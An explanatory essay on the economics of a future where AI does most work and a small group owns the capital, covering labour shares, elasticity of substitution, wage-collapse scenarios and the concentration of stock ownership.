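# AI-driven inequality that leaves most people with limited but reasonable lives: how to assess such futures

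## What the scenario claims and what an assessment has to settle

The constrained-majority scenario is a possible future in which artificial intelligence (AI) does most productive work and a small group of people owns most of the chips, data centres, robots, energy supply and company shares behind it. Everyone else lives adequately but has little access to resources, power or advancement. They depend on a floor, the living standard that people who own and earn little can count on in practice. Economists worried about such futures in the 1960s. The worry returned in 2025 and 2026, mostly under the name "permanent underclass", which also covers much harsher futures in which the floor is very low or missing.

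### An ordinary household

Suppose AI has been able to do most paid work for about twenty years, and a couple with two children lives in a mid-sized city. Neither parent has a full-time job, though one earns a little by looking after elderly neighbours. A monthly payment from the state covers food, clothes and the rent on a decent flat. Their medical care is better than anything a rich person could buy in the 2020s. Films, games and private tutoring cost them almost nothing.

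The family cannot afford a house on the coast near the capital. Nobody can make more of that coastline, so its price depends on what the richest bidders will pay, and the growth that makes medicine cheap does not lower it. They also cannot afford much computing power. They have an AI assistant, but an owner can rent enough chips to run a company staffed by AI. If the daughter has an idea for a business, she competes with people who can try hundreds of ideas at once.

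Both parents vote, but they have lost the other source of power that working people used to have, which was the ability to stop working. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sees this as a threat to democracy. Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, quotes him as saying that democracy's balance of power depends on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value". The parents have also lost the usual ways to move up, because higher pay, promotion and founding a firm all require somebody to want human work.

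"Medium-term" here means the decades after AI can do most work, roughly the time it takes children born around the transition to reach middle age. An assessment can leave the starting date open, as long as land, energy and chips are still scarce and people still live on Earth under recognisable governments. Much of the online debate concerns a later period, in which people own moons or galaxies, and conclusions about that period do not apply to this one.

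### Four outcomes that lie close to it

Mass destitution can start from the same ownership as the constrained-majority scenario, but in a destitute world the payment never comes or does not cover food and rent. A society could also pass through destitution on its way to the constrained-majority scenario. *Open Thread 415*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that people in the first occupations AI affects may have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough to help them, and that this group could be very large.

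Widely shared abundance is harder to separate from this scenario, because the household's flat, food and medicine might look the same in both worlds. The test is whether ordinary people hold a real share of the assets and can change their position. Writers disagree about how likely the scenario is partly because they draw this line in different places. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander calls the futures that end in capture by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and unlimited plenty. In the open thread, he also allows that inequality of money might be permanent even when everyone is richer than today. That would count as a constrained-majority world if the poorer majority also lacked power and access to scarce things, so the range of such futures may be wider than "tiny shoreline" suggests.

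In the constrained-majority scenario, the owners hold their property under law and elections continue, unlike in a seizure of the state, where a few people take over the government itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One of them, the "dominance doctrine", expects the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming military and economic power over everyone else. That future differs from the constrained-majority scenario and has different remedies. The two can overlap, though, since owners who fund campaigns and run essential services might come to control a state without a coup.

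AI takeover scenarios drop the assumption that people stay in charge. Amadori and colleagues group them under the "extinction doctrine", which includes slow versions in which people cede control to AI systems one function at a time. The constrained-majority scenario belongs to their remaining camp, the "replacement doctrine". Its adherents expect AI to do some or nearly all of the work people do now, while people still take part in the economy, if only as consumers and owners of capital.

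Two recent essays question whether such a world can exist for long. *On Owning Galaxies*, a forum post, rejects the assumption that property rights would survive very advanced AI. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* describes a pyramid with AI and robots at the base, a very thin layer of shareholders in the middle, and the state at the top. Because the state enforces property rights, it can also redefine them, so on this view the owners are not safe either. Neither essay shows that the scenario could not last for a few decades, which is the period at issue.

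### Capital, income shares and the Gini coefficient

Capital means everything productive other than human work, including machines, buildings, chips and software. Money can buy capital but is not capital in this sense. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. If a country earns 100 and workers receive 60 of it, the labour share is 60% and the capital share is 40%.

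The British economist James Meade showed how these shares feed into inequality. Meade (1964), in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, used a short formula:

top group's share of all income = (its share of property income × capital share) + (its share of earnings × labour share)

In Britain in 1959, by Meade's rough estimate, the 5% of people with the highest incomes received 66% of all income from property but only 17% of all earnings. With a labour share of 85%, they therefore received 0.66 × 0.15 + 0.17 × 0.85, or about 24% of all income. If automation cut the labour share to 75%, their share would rise to 29%, even if nobody bought or sold any assets. Meade stopped at 75%, but the same formula can be applied to lower labour shares.

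| Labour share | Top 5%'s share of all income | Gini coefficient, two-group version |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 24% | 0.19 |
| 75% | 29% | 0.24 |
| 25% | 54% | 0.49 |
| 0% | 66% | 0.61 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The figures in the last column are calculated as if incomes were equal within the top 5% and equal within the other 95%. The coefficient is then the top group's share of income minus its share of the population. Real coefficients are higher because incomes also differ within each group.

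The table uses 1959 patterns of ownership and is not a forecast, but it shows why ownership matters much more once wages shrink. When most income comes from work, property can be very concentrated without causing extreme differences in income. In 1960 the wealthiest 5% of people in Britain owned 75% of personal wealth, yet on Meade's figures the top 5% of earners and owners together received only about a quarter of income.

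The Gini coefficient stays the same if everyone's income is multiplied by ten. A country where the majority goes hungry can therefore have the same coefficient as one where the majority lives like the household above. No single measure of inequality can identify the constrained-majority scenario on its own, so an assessment also has to measure the floor of living standards.

### Where the idea comes from

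Meade used the name "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise" for a future in which automation drastically cuts the labour share. He modelled it on Mauritius, then a poor sugar island where a few estates owned the best land and labour was plentiful. An automated Britain would be a richer version. Automation can raise output per worker and still lower wages, because wages in a competitive market depend on how much one additional worker adds to output, which automation can reduce. A few highly profitable industries would need hardly any staff, wages would fall, and displaced workers would become butlers, footmen and kitchen maids to the very rich.

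That same year, an American group called the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) published a different picture of the majority. It thought that computers combined with self-regulating machines would leave people with no work at all, and that a permanent jobless class was already forming "in the midst of potential abundance". The committee blamed the link between jobs and incomes, because an economy that distributes the right to consume mainly through wages cannot distribute what it makes once it stops needing workers. It proposed an adequate income for every individual and family as a matter of right.

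Mass unemployment did not follow. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* gives the usual explanation, that human wants are unlimited and people freed from one task find another. A milder version of the worry survived in the economist Tyler Cowen's 2013 book *Average Is Over*. It described an America in which the top 10 to 15% are extremely wealthy and the rest, as McBain (2013) summarised it, work in frustrating jobs for stagnant or falling wages. The newer argument is about what happens if most people no longer work, as they still do in Cowen's account.

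Rudolf Laine made that argument in a December 2024 essay on capital after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do. He starts by observing that talent is surprisingly hard to buy. The space company Blue Origin began two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX still beat it. Exceptional people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise and often unmoved by pay. AI removes these obstacles, because anyone with enough chips can run copies of the best system. People with capital can then buy results directly, and people without capital lose the one thing they could offer instead, which is their talent.

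Laine draws two consequences. The first concerns the state. Since the industrial revolution, governments have needed educated and fairly prosperous citizens in order to compete with other governments, and that reason for treating people well would disappear. The second is that social positions would freeze. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* puts the mechanism plainly: if everyone has equally good AI investment advice, everyone earns the same rate of return. Take a family with $50,000 and an owner with $5 billion, and let both fortunes double every five years. After twenty years the family has $800,000 and the owner $80 billion. The family is sixteen times richer and the ratio between them is still one to 100,000. (This assumes that both reinvest everything. A family that has to live on its returns falls further behind.)

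Laine thought governments could pay for a universal basic income (UBI), a regular unconditional cash payment to everyone, and he did not predict poverty. His best case resembles a much richer, more unequal and more static Norway. His argument depends on AI doing nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than people, and he offered no proof that this will happen. He and Luke Drago later developed the part about the state in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), and an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel took up the part about ownership.

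By then the idea had become a joke. City Journal's *The Permanent Underclass Is Already Here* traces it to a meme among San Francisco engineers, "You have [blank] months to escape the permanent underclass", in which readers fill the blank with their guess of when AI will automate almost all work. Executives made the idea respectable. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI could create an "unemployed or very-low-wage" underclass, at first among people of lower cognitive ability. In her essay that spring, Sun reported that most people she knew in the AI industry thought the median person was "screwed", but also that most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass.

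It is unclear how sincerely people in the industry hold the belief. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, Sun told Truex that the phrase is in many ways hyperbole, but that the vast majority of the AI people she knew expected more inequality and less mobility. Their expertise is in software, which is unusually easy to automate because it is easy to check whether a program runs. Sun suspects that they overestimate how quickly other work will follow, which is a good reason to treat their expectations as weak evidence about the economy.

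The word "underclass" causes confusion because it is used in different senses. In the American debates of the 1980s, it referred to joblessness combined with crime, drug abuse and illiteracy. The City Journal article on how AI will create an underclass uses this older sense when it warns that an AI-funded UBI would produce the group it is supposed to prevent. An Arabic-language article of August 2026, Al Bayan's *هل يسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي في ظهور "طبقة اجتماعية" جديدة؟*, offers a more usable definition, the combination of low pay, no productive assets, insecure work and blocked mobility. By that definition, someone with a job or a comfortable flat can belong to the underclass.

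### Five facts that any version has to state

Writers who seem to disagree about the scenario are often describing different arrangements. They have to specify these facts about their version before anyone can judge it.

1. Who owns what. "A small group" can mean very different numbers. The inequality economist Branko Milanović, in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, imagines possibly thousands of people with extraordinary wealth, and below them a larger class with high incomes from both work and capital. Milanović (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, written with Nils Gilman, puts that second class at about 3% of Americans today. It also matters whether the same people own the chips, the land and the energy.

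2. What the rest receive, as an amount and as a list of what it buys. Milanović's bottom class gets a minimum benefit for life and cheap streaming. Alexander is far more hopeful: if the economy grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people without savings as well off as they are now. Anyone who thinks that justice requires only that everybody has enough will care most about this fact.

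3. Through which channel it reaches them. Meade's majority lives on wages and the 1964 committee's on a legal right to income, while Alexander counts on a mixture of government welfare and private charity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Sun that he would rather see society pay for many more jobs in teaching and nursing, which would leave people some leverage as workers.

4. Who could withdraw it. An employer can dismiss a servant, a donor can lose interest, and a parliament can cut a benefit. Shares in a household's own name are harder to take away, although a state that can rewrite property rights can take those too.

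5. How long it lasts. A bad decade followed by recovery is a different thing from a position that children inherit, and Al Bayan reserves the word "permanent" for the inherited kind. The extreme case is lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard to change for a very long time. Laine's frozen ranks would be an example, whereas Milanović expects his four-class society to be politically turbulent, with some of the very rich recruiting the discontented against their rivals.

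## Estimate what happens to wages

Wages determine how much most people would need from the floor. If ordinary work still pays well, most people can support themselves even in a heavily automated economy. Both the labour share and the real wage (what an hour of work buys) matter, and they can move in opposite directions.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital replaces labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, it is 0.5. Economists call capital and labour gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

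The elasticity determines how the labour share changes as capital accumulates. If capital per worker rises by 1% and the elasticity is 2, the return on each machine falls by 0.5% relative to wages, so the owners' total income grows faster than the workers'. If the elasticity is 0.5, the return falls by 2% relative to wages, and the owners' total income falls relative to the workers'. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare the case of complements to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If the owners keep digging new ones, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits.

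A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, puts numbers on this:

output = (0.4 × capital^ρ + 0.6 × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity and 0.4 is the weight on capital. With one unit of capital and one of labour, output is 1 and workers receive 0.6 of it. Suppose capital rises to 100 units while labour stays at one. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and the square root of 100 is 10, so output becomes (0.4 × 10 + 0.6)², or 21.2. Labour contributes 0.6 of the 4.6 inside the brackets, so workers receive 13% of output. That is 2.76, or 4.6 times what they received at the start.

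| Elasticity | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 99% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 60% | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 21 times | 13% | 4.6 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 41 times | 1.5% | unchanged |

Workers can therefore earn more than before and still fall far behind owners. At an elasticity of 2, workers' pay rises 4.6-fold while owners' income rises 46-fold. More capital doesn't lower the wage in any case in this table. Even when capital is a perfect substitute for labor, the wage stays the same, so an outright fall in pay needs another cause.

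### How pay can fall outright

Pay falls as machines that do the same work get cheaper. Suppose a robot that can do everything a warehouse worker does costs $100,000, loses a tenth of its value each year and has to earn its owner a 5% return. The robot then costs $15,000 a year, and no firm will pay a person more than that for the same work. If the robot's price drops to $20,000, the limit on the worker's pay drops to $3,000 a year. Workers displaced by earlier machines avoided this limit by moving to jobs that the machines could not do, but once no such jobs are left, the limit applies to everyone.

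How much a fall in wages hurts people depends on prices. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work, and wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace a person. Its formula implies that if machines improve equally at every kind of work, prices fall along with money wages and real pay holds steady. Real pay falls when machines improve faster at a person's job than at making what that person buys, and land is the extreme case because machines can't make more of it.

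A falling labour share is a much weaker warning sign than a falling wage, and *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives a separate threshold for each. When the supply of AI expands, the labour share falls if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1. The wage falls only if the elasticity is above 1/α, where α is the income share of ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles. If that share is a third, the wage threshold is 3. Between 1 and 3, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income. Above 3, AI replaces workers so readily that wages fall despite the extra output.

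### Tool, partial automation, full automation

A single elasticity cannot describe the whole transition, because AI may start as a complement and end as a substitute. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) therefore models three regimes. Production in the model needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. The paper then examines where each income share ends up if AI keeps improving.

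| Regime | Physical capital | Human work | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | settles below 100% | receives the rest | falls to zero |
| Partial automation | settles below 100% | receives the rest | falls to zero |
| Full automation | rises to 100% | falls to zero | falls to zero |

Partial automation leads to the same long-run outcome as tool use because people move into the tasks that AI cannot do. Labor for those tasks is scarce, so the economy spends a growing share of its income on it. But output rises much further than under tool use, and the early increase in inequality may last longer. Under full automation, human labor is no longer scarce for any task, and hardware becomes the bottleneck.

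AI software earns nothing in the long run, even when AI does all the work, because anyone who has the software can copy it onto every suitable machine, and only the machines are scarce. That result assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes. A company with a monopoly on the best software could keep much more. These are also long-run limits with no dates attached, and an economy could spend decades approaching any of them.

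### Capital and labour have been complements so far

Most historical evidence puts the elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and co-authors of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, dating from 1961 to 2017, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. Broader history also supports this, since the capital share in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, and inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input.

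In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate an elasticity of 0.92 for the United States and about 0.72 for eleven other industrialised countries. They argue that automation which lowers the labour share would still raise average wages in all twelve countries, and calculate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The direction of this effect is plausible, but its estimated size deserves little trust because it depends on the units used for capital. Their equation contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars or euros, and counting capital in thousands of dollars could reverse the sign of the effect. They also warn that if the labour share fell because firms gained market power, wages would fall with it.

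All these estimates describe machines that needed people to run them. A third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands, unless a robot can swing it. Trammell and Patel accept that capital and labour were complements in the past, but expect them to become substitutes once labour is no longer a bottleneck.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that a low elasticity between tasks protects wages less than it seems to. In its model, work is divided into small tasks and machines take over the simplest first. If the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour and the tasks depend strongly on each other (an elasticity of 0.2), wages rise almost sevenfold until machines can do about 83% of tasks. By the time machines can do 91%, wages have lost 85% of their peak value. There are then too few tasks left that only people can do, so some people have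 to do tasks that machines can also do, and pay drops to what a machine earns. When this happens depends on the ratio of capital to labour, not on the elasticity.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Wages in this model depend on how quickly automation advances relative to growth in the stock of machines. Automation eventually makes workers less scarce, while saving and investment add machines and make workers scarcer again. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the model.

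| Scenario | What machines take over | What wages do |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all | rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | everything within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | everything within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | a large block quickly, with a long tail left over | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

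Under business as usual, output grows by about 2% a year. In the AGI scenarios, growth eventually reaches 18% a year, but wages collapse. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages end at a little over a third of their starting level. Output can grow this fast without raising wages because, after the collapse, a worker earns only as much as one unit of capital, no matter how much capital there is.

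The best reply extends the same model. If AI also automates research, productivity rises and increases the return on everything, including work. If this raises wages by 5% a year, a wage that had fallen to 36% of its old level would recover fully in about 21 years. The loss would not be permanent, though those two decades would be very bad for anyone without savings.

Another extension has the opposite effect on wages. Korinek and Suh add an input that nobody can produce, such as minerals, and give it 10% of income. Wages then peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25. They expect both faster research and fixed resources to matter but have no model that combines them, so whether wages recover remains an open question.

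In the version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top can earn ever more while machines devalue everyone else's work. A constrained-majority world could therefore arise even while the average wage is rising.

### Weak links

The strongest case for wages holding up is that production depends on many different tasks, and the least productive ones limit output. A kindergarten with perfect lesson plans still needs somebody in the room. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which every task is essential and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Making a third of that economy infinitely productive, their rough stand-in for automating all cognitive work, raises output by less than a fifth. The remaining two thirds limit output, and the people who do that work become more valuable.

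The long-run split of income between workers and capital depends on what happens to the last few tasks that people do. If people must always do 3% of tasks, capital's share eventually falls to zero and all income goes to workers. If machines take over every task within a finite time, capital's share rises to 100%. If some human task always remains but the fraction keeps shrinking, capital's share settles near 36%, not far from today's level. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern, growth looks almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so present-day growth figures are of very little use in predicting which case will occur.

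Restrepo gives the best reply. He separates bottleneck work, which an economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth does not require. He counts energy, food, logistics and science as bottlenecks, and hospitality and the arts as probably supplementary. If computing power keeps growing and can do any task at some cost, it eventually becomes profitable to use it on every bottleneck. The work left to humans then doesn't limit growth, so wages for it cannot keep rising indefinitely. Restrepo still expects average wages to stay above their pre-AGI level, but not to rise with the economy.

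Much of the remaining disagreement is about speed. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth cannot accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, where all machines improve as quickly as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, because its author expects earlier automation.

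The historical evidence cannot settle this. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The weak-link argument holds as long as weak links remain, but the model cannot be used to predict how long that will be.

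### Work that people want from people

Wages might also hold up because customers prefer human workers. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that farm machinery replaced most jobs in the economy and labour still thrived. Although computers are everywhere, American business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4% of GDP. When machines make something very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and have more left for other things. Some of that money may go to teachers, nurses and live musicians.

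Even a small preference for services provided by humans could support high total pay. Suppose workers earn 60% of an economy of size 1, so their total pay is 0.6. If the economy grows twentyfold with the same population, and people spend just 5% of all income on services that only a human can provide, workers would receive 5% of 20, which is 1. Their total pay would be two thirds higher, even though labour's share of income would be only 5%. Workers would be in service jobs, as in Meade's country of butlers and footmen, but they would be well paid.

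Restrepo doubts people would keep preferring human workers. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never gets tired and matches the best human therapists, and he asks who would still insist on a human one. If enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch, the cost of that computing power caps the human therapist's wage too.

This reply is convincing where customers care about the result, as parents of a sick child do, but weaker where they care who does the work. People can want to hear a violinist in concert without believing that she plays better than a recording. The example therefore depends on whether rich customers would keep spending 5% of a growing income on other people's time or would eventually have enough of it. There is little evidence either way.

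Laws could also keep some jobs human. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for those that a society may reserve for people, such as judge, priest and lawmaker. With enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even after full automation becomes technically possible. But a government that held back automation to maximise wage growth would eventually give up almost all of the output that full automation could have produced.

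### Does the labour share go to zero?

Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to the owners of robots to approach 100%. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share could rise from 30% to 70% or 80% and stop there. He argues that labour's share would vanish only if capital and labour were perfect substitutes or capital grew without limit.

The perfect-substitutes route is less distinct than Albrecht suggests. In the last row of the first table, machines are perfect substitutes and the wage is unchanged. The labour share is tiny only because there are 100 units of capital. Both routes therefore depend on capital continuing to grow.

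Albrecht doubts that it would. Savers might want 3% a year for their patience. A machine might also lose 5% of its value each year to wear and another 25% because next year's model is better, so it would have to earn 33% of its price every year. If returns fall below that level, people stop adding to the stock of machines. Fast progress in AI makes human work easier to replace, but it also makes existing AI lose its value sooner.

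Obsolescence raises the cost of machine work only at first, because a machine becomes obsolete when a new one does the same work for less. If the price of a machine that does a given amount of work falls by 25% a year, after five years it is 24% of its starting level. A machine that must earn 33% of its price each year then has to earn just under 8% of the original price. Without obsolescence, it would have had to earn 8% all along. By then, machine work is therefore cheaper than it would have been without the progress, and its cost keeps falling for as long as the progress lasts.

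Limits on land and energy are a better reason to expect capital to stop growing, and Albrecht mentions them too. But in Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource, wages collapse even though the labour share stays above zero.

The limit may also be a long way off. Restrepo puts the computing capacity of all machines at about 10^21 operations a second and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Machine capacity would therefore need to grow at least 80,000-fold to match the brains of eight billion people. It grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace an 80,000-fold increase would take about 44 years. (Most jobs need far less computing power than a whole brain, so wages could change much sooner.) Albrecht is probably right that the labour share will stay above zero in the decades at issue here. But a positive labour share doesn't rule out the constrained-majority scenario,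 since by Meade's formula the top 5% get more than half of all income even when the labour share is 25%.

### What the data show so far

The American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures that Autor and Kausik cite. The present generation of AI cannot have caused that fall, because it began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Economists' explanations include globalisation, weaker unions and the rise of dominant firms. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that the AI boom looks set to add to the decline. Minniti and co-authors (2025), whom Growiec and colleagues cite, found that the development of AI lowers the labour share across European regions, but this does not show that anyone's pay fell.

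The evidence on pay itself is thin. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes even the strongest early findings as weak signals, since earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data. Growiec and colleagues call the economic effects of AI disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, and blame slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganise.

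Tawil's paper for the Carnegie Endowment sorts the main views on jobs into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar labour within about a decade, the "patient" expect a mix of displacement and help over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it destroys. It is hard to tell from current wage figures which camp is right. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise a little before they collapse, so several more years of rising pay would fit all three views.

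## Estimate who will own the capital

When wages supply only a small part of income, most people's position depends on what they own. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued that ownership will become far more unequal unless governments tax capital heavily. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when capital and labour were complements, but expect him to be right once machines can operate without workers.

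### What Americans own now

The Gini coefficient for income in the United States is 0.42 before taxes and benefits. For wealth it is 0.75, and about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of capital, the Gini coefficient for income would rise towards 0.75 as the labour share fell towards zero. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise above that, because richer people hold the kinds of capital that automation makes more productive.

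Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but a cheap house is poor capital for an automated economy. Nobody can use it to make chips, run robots or generate power, and the very rich won't bid for it as they do for beaches. The land under it is worth little by itself. The median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of that price therefore pays for an ageing building and for being close to other people, neither of which is much use to a robot factory. A family that owns its home still saves the rent, which makes an income floor easier to live on, but the house gives it almost no share in the economy's growth.

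Company shares do give their owners a share in the growth, and they are much more concentrated.

| American households, by wealth | Share of all public stock | Average holding, compared with the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 times |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.02 times |

The Gini coefficient calculated from these four groups is 0.90, and the true figure is probably higher because holdings also differ within the top 1%. If all income followed the same pattern, an average member of the poorer half would receive 2% of the average income. The economy would have to grow fifty-fold before that 2% matched today's average. At the 18% annual growth that Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios eventually reach, this would take about 24 years. Very small holdings could therefore eventually support a decent life, but about 42%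 of Americans had no shares in 2022.

### What would widen the gap

Capital ownership will not necessarily become more unequal. Trammell and Patel expect the Gini coefficient for income to settle at perhaps 0.95 if everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same fraction of their income, earns the same return and avoids sudden losses. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving or returns would push the coefficient above 0.95.

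Rich people have historically saved a larger share of their income than poor people. Economists disagree about why, but the reason hardly matters here. Once nearly all income comes from investments, anyone who keeps saving more than others ends up near the top, and rising wages no longer help the rest catch up.

Large fortunes can earn higher returns because they can cover the fixed costs of some investments. Piketty found that among America's biggest university endowments between 1980 and 2010, the larger ones earned higher returns. He attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Much of the fastest growth also happens in young private firms, where only founders, early employees and large investors hold shares. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% now. One cause is that more of a company's value lies in technology that is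 hard for outsiders to assess. A large investor can send experts to examine it, but a small one has to guess and so offers less. Trammell and Patel add that a company gains little from selling shares to the public if the public has hardly any money.

Young firms also make new people rich, which currently limits the advantage of old fortunes. That stops when AI systems that somebody already owns do the work of entrepreneurs.

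Inheritance would then matter much more. Most people now build wealth by saving from their wages. Without wages, young people would have only what their parents gave them, which would depend on how much the parents owned per child and how much of it they passed on. Heirs have often spent their family's fortune, and in an automated economy nobody could earn one back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich families to rely more on trusts that pay descendants an income but stop them from spending the capital. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law makes them spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 20% could still grow by about 15% a year.

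People can also lose their share of the capital by selling it. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises a scenario in which some people buy up others' galaxies, and argues that such inequality becomes permanent only because the rules let people trade their claims. Likewise on Earth, if everyone received equal shares and could sell them, some would sell early, and their children would own nothing.

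### Two fortunes over 30 years

In this example, a family starts with $100,000 and an owner with $100 million. Both reinvest everything for 30 years, but the owner earns a higher return. The last row of the table applies the same two rates of return to all public shares, with the richest 10% earning the higher rate and everyone else the lower one.

| | Family 5%, owner 6% | Family 20%, owner 30% |
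|---|---|---|
| Family's fortune after 30 years | $432,000 | $24 million |
| Owner's fortune after 30 years | $574 million | $262 billion |
| Owner's fortune as a multiple of the family's (1,000 at the start) | 1,329 | 11,037 |
| Bottom 90%'s share of public stock (7% at the start) | 5.4% | 0.7% |

In the first case the ratio between the fortunes grows by about a third, and in the second it grows 11-fold. The ratio grows more in the second case because the gap between the two returns is larger, not because the returns are higher. With returns of 21% and 20%, the ratio would grow by only 28%. High returns matter because they make a large gap possible.

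Differences in saving, however, matter more as returns rise. If both sides earn 5% but the family spends a quarter of its returns, the ratio grows by 43% over 30 years. If both earn 20% and the family still spends a quarter, the ratio grows 3.6-fold.

Over a few decades, who owns capital now therefore matters more than how much the wealth gap widens, unless returns become very high. Albrecht argues that people would eventually stop adding machines, which implies long-run returns of only 3 to 5% a year after wear and obsolescence. That rules out a lasting gap between returns of 30% and 20%. Trammell and Patel expect returns to hold up, because robots would stay useful however many there were. If Albrecht is right, the wealth gap would widen slowly, but the richest tenth of Americans would still start with 93% of public shares.

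Ordinary savers might try to acquire capital before the transition. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI replaces all human work and each household receives AI labour in proportion to its wealth at the time of the transition. Everyone saves more to get ahead, so they all consume less and nobody's relative position improves. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16%, compared with about 3% if wealth brings no extra AI labour. The model assumes that all households hold the same beliefs about AI and can all save more. In practice, people who saw the change coming and had money to spare would have an advantage.

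### Countries that own little capital

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. The poorer countries had plenty of workers who lacked good equipment, so imported machines and methods raised output quickly. When machines can run without workers, a large workforce no longer attracts machines to a country, and Trammell and Patel expect catch-up growth to slow or end. If one country has $200,000 of capital per person and another has $20,000, and both stocks grow at the same rate, the first will still have ten times as much capital per person.

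Natural resources would help some countries, as oil already draws data centres to the Gulf. But resources earn only about 5% of world income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their share of world income would probably not exceed 5% for a long time. These countries do not own all the resources, and even in South Africa foreigners own about half.

Countries can also lack access to the best AI. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the 193 countries without a frontier AI developer have more to fear than American workers, who can at least vote for the government that taxes and regulates the developers. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model to a short list of customers, which at first included no firm or government outside the United States. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start. A short delay may matter little for office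 work, but it could be harmful in financial trading or cyber defence, where one side's AI has to beat the other's.

The countries in this account still get richer. They sell machinery, suits and holidays to the rest of the world, but these exports buy a shrinking share of a fast-growing global economy. This resembles a constrained-majority world, with countries in place of households. Leicht thinks middle-sized rich countries could make the situation worse by shutting out American AI. Their firms would work with inferior tools, lose customers and then need protection. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later rejoined world markets, but they were growing faster than everyone else at the time.

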